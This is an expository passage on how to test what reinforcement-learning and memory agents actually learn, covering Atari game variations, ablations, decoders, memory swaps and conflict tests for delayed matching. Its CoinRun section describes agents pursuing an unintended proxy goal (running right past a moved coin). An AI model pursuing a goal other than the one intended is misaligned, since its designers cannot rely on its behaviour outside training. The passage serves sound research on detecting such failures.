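A collapse in performance shows that the agent depended on something the experimenter changed, but not necessarily on the suspected cue. The new frames may look unlike anything in training. If the encoder represents them inaccurately, the agent will fail even if the rest of the network would have chosen correctly from an accurate representation. In Freeway, the agent receives the last four frames together, and in training those frames would have shown traffic moving, so four frames of stationary traffic would be unfamiliar.

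In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) left the game unchanged but trimmed a random part of the empty border around the image, which moved everything on the screen by the same amount. A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost 88% of its score. The objects kept their positions relative to each other, so a shortcut like the one in Pong would have worked as well as before.

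Such failures don't necessarily come from the encoder, either. Two agents received exact object coordinates instead of images, yet their performance fell by 50% and 44% when every coordinate shifted. They had apparently learned responses tied to particular places on the screen. When Derstroff and colleagues trained the same two designs on positions relative to the player, performance fell by 5% or less.

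The same pixel-based PPO agent lost only 7% on the HackAtari variations in their test. The contrast with the collapses of 2025 is less surprising given that the two papers used different sets of variations, and the later one measured losses with the lowest possible score as zero instead of the score from random play. An average drop over HackAtari is therefore hard to interpret without the list of variations and the score used as zero.

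The word "easier" also needs care, because Delfosse and colleagues define a simplification as a change after which people do at least as well. People already know that a parked car is easier to avoid than a moving one, but a network that starts from random weights doesn't. The study's order also favoured the variation, since everyone had played the game for at least 25 minutes before trying it. They could then keep learning for another 15 minutes, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A second group that played the original twice would show how much of the improvement came from practice, and scores from each person's first attempt at the variation would make a fairer comparison with the agents.

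Some variations also change which actions earn points. In Kangaroo, the player scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a joey at the top of the screen. Agents tend to put fighting ahead of reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys makes the way to the joey safe but also removes the points for fighting. Fighting did earn points in the original game, so the collapse in a fighting agent's score shows that it had learned a narrow way to earn points, which is a different fault from following the wrong paddle in Pong.

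Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has standardised the difficulty of the variations, which makes the drops hard to interpret. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games also lost points on most variations, and on several games changing only the objects' appearance was enough to lower scores. But Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues warn that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They want results reported separately for changes to appearance, dynamics and reward, and for easier and harder versions.

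For Pong, a few further controls would help to separate the explanations:

- Recolour the opponent's paddle, or add a stationary block of the same size, while leaving the opponent's movements alone. If the agent copes, an unfamiliar frame is a less likely reason for its failure on LazyEnemy.
- Train a new agent on LazyEnemy from the start. If it learns to play well, the variation isn't too hard for that kind of network. This used to be expensive, but in JAXtari a PPO agent can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour.
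- Draw the opponent's paddle a known distance from where it would normally be, and measure how far the agent's paddle moves in response.

If an agent relies on a cue, removing the cue should lower its score, but many other faults would lower it too. Contradicting the cue should produce a particular mistake. If the experimenter draws the opponent's paddle 20 pixels too high and the agent's paddle ends up 15 pixels too high on average, the agent is following the opponent closely. Misreading the altered frame could also make the agent miss the ball, but the misses would be unlikely to grow with the displacement.

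### From an extra pellet to a moved coin

Experimenters built small contradictions like this by hand before HackAtari. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) trained a version of DQN whose internal representations they could turn back into images. In Ms. Pac-Man, these images suggested that the agent had memorised where Pac-Man was on the screen. When the researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path from training, the agent left it uneaten and repeated its trained moves. In Space Invaders, the agent cleared a triangular formation of ships by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent tried the same strategy and failed.

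These are a few chosen examples with no success rates, from an agent trained on 10 million frames, so they don't show how often such agents replay old moves. Another possible explanation for the pellet result is that the agent registered the extra pellet but didn't change course because one pellet is worth very little. Making the extra pellet worth much more, in both training and testing, would have been a stronger test.

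In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created a clearer conflict in CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues used to measure the effect of training variety. The agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues moved it to other places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

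In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to teach. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. Either can produce a low score, so the experimenter also has to record what the agent did.

The agent had trained on many different layouts, but every layout had the coin in the same place, so running to the right and going to the coin always earned the same reward. More levels of that kind would not have separated the two goals. Image-transfer tests have the same limitation. If the rule and some other goal call for the same responses to every new picture, a perfect score doesn't show which one the agent learned.

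When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let it appear in larger and larger regions around that corner. These agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large. The variety needed evidently depends on the game, so an experimenter can't assume that a few exceptions in training will be enough.

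A conflict test also needs a comparison score from an agent that ignores the intended goal. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. With a baseline that high, the first score is weak evidence that the standard agent was pursuing the coin. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck.

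Even a clear failure may be consistent with several wrong goals. The CoinRun agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. This behavior is consistent with "move right" and rules out "go to the wall and stop".

In another maze, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, choosing by colour over shape. Nothing in training favoured shape over colour, and Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralisation only if the experimenter meant the agent to collect lines. Either way, the test shows which feature the agent had learned to pursue.

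### Making the familiar image the wrong answer

Delayed matching can have the same ambiguity as CoinRun. Suppose that in training the agent sees a sample, then some distractors, and then chooses between the sample and a new image. The agent can earn full reward by following either the rule "choose the sample" or the rule "choose the image that looks familiar". Replacing every photograph with a new one doesn't show which rule it learned, because the sample is still the only familiar choice.

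To test whether an agent goes by familiarity or has learned the intended rule, the experimenter can show a distractor twice during the delay and the sample only once, then offer both as choices. The distractor should be more familiar, so the agent should choose it if it goes by familiarity, and the sample if it has learned the rule. If there is only one test image, the experimenter can show a distractor again, as Shetty and Kreiman did, so that the correct answer is "different". Their model always mistook a lone distractor for the sample, but did so on only 15.3% of trials when it also had to name the distractor's category.

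An agent could also be choosing the image it saw most recently. When the distractor comes after the sample, choosing by recency and choosing by familiarity give the same answer, so the experimenter needs another test to separate them, much as Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall. If training marks the sample with a coloured frame, the experimenter can show the distractor twice before the sample instead of after it, so that the sample is more recent but less familiar.

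| Strategy | Sample against a new image | Sample against a distractor shown twice after it | Sample against an image shown twice before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sample | High | High | High |
| Choose the more familiar image | High | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Choose the more recent image | High | Near 0% | High |
| Guess because the extra images disrupt memory | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

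The trials in the first column should include the same repeated images as the others and differ only in the final choice. Otherwise, the higher memory load could cause a drop in score. Scores well below 50% are especially useful because an agent that forgets the sample, or whose encoder can't tell the images apart, would normally score about 50%.

Most real agents will probably score somewhere in between. Suppose the agent follows the rule on a share *r* of trials, follows familiarity on a share *f*, and guesses on the rest. Let *A* be its accuracy when the two agree, as they do against a new image, and *C* its accuracy when they conflict. A guess is right half the time, so

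*A* = *r* + *f* + ½(1 − *r* − *f*)

*C* = *r* + ½(1 − *r* − *f*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f* = *A* − *C*, and adding them gives *r* = *A* + *C* − 1. With hypothetical scores of *A* = 95% and *C* = 35%, the agent follows familiarity on 60% of trials, follows the rule on 30%, and guesses on the other 10%.

The conflict score alone would be much less informative. If *C* is 50%, the agent may be guessing on every trial, in which case *A* will also be 50%. Or it may follow the rule half the time and familiarity the other half, in which case *A* will be 100%. The calculation assumes that the agent mixes its strategies in the same proportions on both kinds of trial. This assumption could fail if, for example, the agent falls back on familiarity only when it has forgotten the sample. Running the test at several delays would help reveal this, because *f* should rise as the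 delay gets longer.

The same approach works for a timing cue, such as a longer gap before images that don't match. The experimenter can swap the gaps, so that the longer one comes before matching images. An agent that relies on timing should then answer "different" when the images are the same.

Adding some conflict trials to training may well remove the problem, as occasionally moving the coin did in CoinRun. But once an agent has trained on trials where repeated distractors are wrong choices, a good score on such trials no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar conflict. The experimenter should keep at least one kind of conflict out of training for the final test.

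## Finding which part of the agent carries the transfer

An agent may pass a transfer test because of structure its designers built in, an encoder pretrained on other images, or what it learned from reward. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which of these is responsible. If the designers included a component that compares the current image with stored ones, that component may handle new images by itself, and the agent may have learned little more from reward than which response means "yes". To find out, the experimenter must change the agent instead of the task, or examine the agent's internal state.

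### Retrieval that works on any image

The Memory Recall Agent, which DeepMind tested on its suite, has a matching operation built in. It retrieves the ten stored entries whose keys (lists of numbers) are closest to its current query, and averages the LSTM states stored with them, giving each a weight proportional to

1 / (ε + squared distance between query and key)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose ε is 0.001, one key matches exactly, and the other nine are at a squared distance of 1. The matching entry then gets about 99% of the weight. If all ten are equally far away, each gets 10%.

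The formula does not depend on which images the agent trained on. Training shapes the encoder, the queries and the keys, but the designers built in the search for close matches. In visuomotor mapping, this search solves much of the task, because the state stored when an image first appeared can include the direction that went with it. Faulkner and colleagues expected the memory to help on this task and on continuous recognition because "determining exact matches" is enough to solve both.

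They also trained separate agents with different combinations of parts. The table shows the percentage of correct trials, first in training and then at interpolation. The change-detection percentages assume 50 trials per episode. Contrastive coding is the extra training goal of recognising which encoded image comes next.

| Added to the LSTM | Visuomotor mapping | Change detection |
|---|---|---|
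| Nothing | 67 / 68 | 53 / 50 |
| Episodic memory | 100 / 100 | 52 / 50 |
| Contrastive coding | 62 / 64 | 97 / 83 |
| Both | 100 / 100 | 98 / 84 |

The agent needed its episodic memory for a perfect score in visuomotor mapping, but the memory made almost no difference in change detection. The agent with only contrastive coding lost 14 points on the held-out change-detection level, as did the agent with both contrastive coding and episodic memory. Episodic memory therefore can't explain the transfer to new colours, even though it is the agent's most obvious mechanism for matching.

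On the visuomotor task, the plain LSTM learned much less than the full agent, but its accuracy didn't drop on new images either. The comparison therefore shows that the memory helped the agent learn the task, but not that an LSTM that had learned the task equally well would have failed to transfer.

### WorkMATe's match signal

Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Working Memory Through Selective Gating and Attentional Tagging*, describe WorkMATe, a small network that models working memory in primates. Its stimuli are patterns of six on/off values, not images. It also receives a signal for the fixation point and a set of inputs that act as a clock. Fixed random connections encode the input, and two memory blocks can each store one encoded input. At every step, a built-in circuit computes for each block

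match = 1 − average absolute difference between the encoded input and the block's contents

The network then chooses an outward response, such as looking left, and an internal action: store the input in block 1, store it in block 2, or ignore it. It learns both choices from reward, although it never gets a reward just for storing an input.

Kruijne and colleagues trained it on four tasks:

- In delayed recognition, the network looks left if two patterns match and right if they don't.
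- In 12-AX, it sees a series of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, it must respond to an X that comes straight after an A. If the last digit was 2, it must respond to a Y straight after a B.
- In ordered recognition, it sees two patterns and must respond when both have appeared again in the same order.
- In the saccade task, it remembers a location and later looks towards it or away from it, depending on the colour of the fixation point.

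For delayed recognition, they trained 750 networks on six successive sets of three new patterns, switching to the next set once accuracy passed 85%. The median network needed about 12,700 trials for the first set, 1,066 for the second and 344 for the sixth. Learning remained enabled throughout, so these figures measure how quickly the networks adapted.

A better measure of transfer is accuracy on the first trial in which a network kept looking at the fixation point until a new test pattern appeared. That accuracy was 87.1% for the second set and about 92.6% for the fifth and sixth sets. The networks had received no feedback on matching the new patterns by then, although their weights could have changed after earlier trials that they ended by looking away.

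The networks had learned to store the first pattern, keep it through the delay, and look left if the match signal was high. This policy works for any patterns, but only because the built-in circuit gives a high signal whenever two patterns are alike. Kruijne and colleagues had in effect supplied a similarity rule, and the networks learned from reward when to use it. The test was also undemanding, because six on/off values allow only 64 patterns.

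Kruijne and colleagues varied the number of memory blocks. Networks with one block took about 25,100 trials to learn the first set, while those with two to four took about 12,600. On the second set, networks with one block took 1,418 trials and the others took about 1,100. The second block therefore sped up the initial learning but wasn't necessary for transfer. A network without the match circuit would be the more important comparison, but they don't report one.

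The other tasks show that the networks learned more from reward than how to respond to a match signal. In ordered recognition, a network might see A, B, C, B. It must not respond to the second B, even though B matches a stored pattern, because C appeared where A should have been. The network has no separate place to record that mismatch. Without being designed to, some networks learned to replace B with C in memory, so that the second B no longer matched anything.

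Built-in parts can also provide shortcuts. When the last letter in 12-AX came at only a few possible times, networks could pass by using their built-in clock without fully learning the rule. Kruijne and colleagues prevented this by mixing sequences of very different lengths. In the saccade task, they replaced the learned storage policy with a correct, fixed one, and median training time fell from about 15,000 trials to 5,000. Learning what to store apparently took up most of the training, though this comparison doesn't measure transfer.

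### Changing one part and retraining

A practical way to begin is to list the agent's parts and note whether the designers fixed each one, other data trained it, or reward trained it. The experimenter then changes one part, trains new agents on the same images from several seeds, and repeats the transfer test. For a visual memory agent, the most useful changes are probably these:

- Replace the pretrained encoder with a frozen random one, and separately with one that learns from reward along with the rest of the agent.
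- Replace the matching memory with a recurrent network, or keep the stored entries but retrieve them at random instead of by closeness.
- Keep the pretrained encoder but replace everything that learned from reward with a handwritten similarity rule.

If the handwritten rule transfers as well as the trained agent, reward training probably added little to transfer.

Changing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. Suppose four kinds of agent all score 95% on training images and get these invented scores on new ones:

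| | Matching memory | Recurrent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | 95% | 90% |
| Encoder trained by reward | 92% | 60% |

Replacing either part alone costs at most 5 points, which might suggest that neither matters much. Replacing both costs 35.

The four agents' equal training scores matter in this example. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, tested an agent that had to reach goals while avoiding moving obstacles. Its built-in "priority field" scores each direction of movement by adding up its danger and its usefulness for reaching the goal. They compared this agent with a transformer and a simpler network that received the same inputs and imitated the same demonstrations. All three trained with 10 obstacles. With 50, the priority-field agent reached 15.2 goals a minute, against 9.7 for the transformer and 12.2 for the simpler network, and it had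 the fewest collisions.

But the priority-field agent had also done better with 10 obstacles, reaching 60.6 goals a minute against 53.4 and 36.5 for the other two, so its built-in structure may mainly have helped it learn the demonstrations. The simpler network still reached the largest share of its goals (33%, against 25% for the priority-field agent), although it collided with something 57 times a minute. Training all three to the same level first would give a fairer test of how much the structure helps with transfer.

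### When the encoder sets the memory limit

Replacing the encoder can also change how an agent responds to memory load. In *Natural constraints explain working memory capacity limitations in sensory-cognitive models*, Xie, Duan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a version of change detection in which several coloured squares appear at once, then reappear after a delay, when one may have a new colour. Each network had an image encoder followed by a recurrent memory, and learned from correct answers instead of reward.

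When Xie and colleagues trained both parts on the task, accuracy was almost perfect however many squares there were. When they instead pretrained the encoder on natural images and froze it, accuracy fell quickly as they added squares, with fewer hits and more false alarms, much as in people. Shrinking the fully trained network or adding noise to it didn't produce the same pattern.

Performance was much closer to chance when the encoder had random weights or was pretrained on handwritten digits, and adding squares had a weaker effect. With larger encoders pretrained on natural images, adding squares still had an effect, but it was smaller.

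To locate the problem, Xie and colleagues trained a simple decoder to detect a colour change from the activity in each layer of the encoder. Decoding was nearly perfect in the early layers for any number of squares but worse in later layers, so much of the information was lost before it reached the memory. A load curve like the human one therefore need not come from a human-like memory rule, or from the memory at all. Applying Cowan's formula to this network would give an estimate of *K* that largely reflected the encoder.

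Showing the items one at a time helps test the encoder explanation, because items can't interfere with each other inside an encoder that processes each image separately. When Xie and colleagues did this in a related task, where the network had to report a remembered colour, the limit appeared only if the recurrent memory was small. With more units, the network soon exceeded human capacity. Unlike people, it also didn't remember the last item best. The encoder explanation is thus fairly convincing for items shown together, but it doesn't explain human limits on sequences.

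A memory's limit can also come from what it learns. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity* describes a model of two brain regions that learned to store several items in the same group of cells, which let it hold more items but less precisely.

### How a recurrent network separates items

Decoders can also help show how a memory works. In an n-back task, the network sees a series of objects and indicates whether the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, 2024) trained recurrent networks on nine such tasks, in which *n* was 1, 2 or 3 and the match depended on location, category or identity. The networks learned from the correct answers and received images through a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

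Lei and colleagues wanted to know how the hidden state keeps several objects apart. It might, for example, store each object in a fixed slot or organise objects by age. A decoder trained on the hidden state at the moment an object appeared did poorly on the same object a step or more later, which is evidence against fixed slots. But the decoder worked equally well on other objects at the moment they appeared, so newly appeared objects shared one code.

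The code for each object changed with the time since the object appeared, and this change was well described by a rotation. The rotation for one object also worked for another object seen equally long ago, but not for the same object after a different delay. The networks were therefore separating items by how long ago they had appeared. This suits n-back because an item from two steps ago is always in the same form when the network has to compare it with the current one.

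A shared procedure like this looks more like a rule than a table of image pairs. But the training set contained only eight objects, seen from different angles. The networks scored above 90% on new views of those objects and did substantially worse on new objects. Lei and colleagues didn't analyse the code for new objects, so their results don't show whether the networks use the same code for them.

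The old decoders and rotations could help show which part of the agent carries the transfer, since the new objects belonged to the same categories as the old ones. If a category decoder failed as soon as a new object appeared, the problem would probably lie in how the network first encodes the object. If the decoder worked at first but failed after the usual rotation, the network would be failing to maintain the object in its usual form. If it worked throughout and the network still gave wrong answers, the problem would more likely lie in the comparison with the current object.

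### Information the agent stores but may not use

A decoder can show that the hidden state contains information, but not that the agent uses it. Lei and colleagues decoded an object's category with more than 85% accuracy from networks trained on several kinds of match, even when the answer depended only on the object's location. Similarly, WorkMATe's random connections preserve differences between patterns even though they are untrained.

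Decoders can also miss information. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), which studies the LSTM of a drone-navigation agent, notes that a decoder may do worse after an interruption because the information is gone or because the network now encodes it differently. It therefore also fits a separate decoder to each condition. In *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), a decoder recovered substantial information about a causal mechanism from a language model's hidden state, but scored only 0.583 out of 1 when the mechanism's delay changed. An experimenter should check that a decoder still works on new images before using it to study them.

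To find out whether the agent uses the information, the experimenter has to change the agent's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. Lei and colleagues pushed the hidden state across a decoder's boundary between two values of a feature. The networks became much less likely to answer "match", which the paper takes as evidence that the networks used this information. However, they mostly became more likely to give no response, whereas they should have switched to "non-match" if the push had simply replaced one remembered value with another. The push may therefore have partly disrupted the memory.

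Disabling a part of a trained agent tests whether that agent relies on the part, while training an agent without the part tests whether it can learn to manage without it. An agent trained without the part may find another strategy. Disabling the part after training leaves no chance to do so, and the remaining parts may receive inputs unlike any they received in training. The agent could even score lower than one that never had the part.

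*MemJev* (2026) tests the contribution of a model's recurrent visual memory in two ways. Training without the memory lowered success from 57.3% to 38.2%. Clearing the final model's memory before each decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames also lowered success. The memory therefore helped during training, and the finished model still depended on it.

Replacing the memory's contents is often more informative than erasing them, because an empty memory may be unfamiliar to the agent. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents that had been trained with rewards to keep notes in files. Blanking the notes cut the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and replacing them with notes of similar length from another task cut it by 11.5. The second result shows that the agents depended on what the notes said as well as on having notes.

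An even stronger test is to predict the new behaviour. Na, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *T4CT*, showed a robot a coloured cube, covered it with a cup, and had the robot pick the matching cube from several. While the cube was covered, they replaced the robot's memory with one from a trial that used a different colour. A standard policy picked the colour from the new memory in only 2 of 9 runs and usually still reached for the original colour. A policy trained with a different method picked the new memory's colour in all 9 runs.

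Na and colleagues trace the difference to a shortcut in training. The standard policy learned by removing noise from demonstrated movements, and the right cube could be identified from a half-noised movement 81% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Training therefore did little to teach the policy to use its memory. These robots learned by imitation, so the same shortcut won't necessarily arise in agents trained by reward.

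Swaps have also worked in agents trained by reward. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps recent steps in full and compresses older ones into a short summary. Decoders recovered hidden features of the task from the summary. Clearing the summary removed its benefit, and inserting one from another task steered the agent's behaviour towards that task. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting them with the hidden state from a solved episode cut this to about 50. Randomising the dimensions of that state most closely tied to the solution raised it back to about 250.

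The same method could test an agent on delayed matching. The experimenter runs two episodes that differ only in the sample, which is a kettle in one and a boot in the other. During the delay, the experimenter copies the agent's memory from the boot episode into the kettle episode. If the agent uses that memory to compare images, it should answer "same" to a boot and "different" to a kettle. Copying the memory from a second kettle episode provides a control, since any drop in accuracy then comes from the copying itself.

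Repeating the swap with new images would test whether the agent uses the same mechanism for them as for the training images. Suppose an agent scores 90% on both training and new images, but follows the swapped memory on 90% of trials with training images and only 55% with new ones. It would then seem to be getting its correct answers on new images from somewhere else, such as a part of the hidden state that the experimenter didn't copy, or a timing cue.
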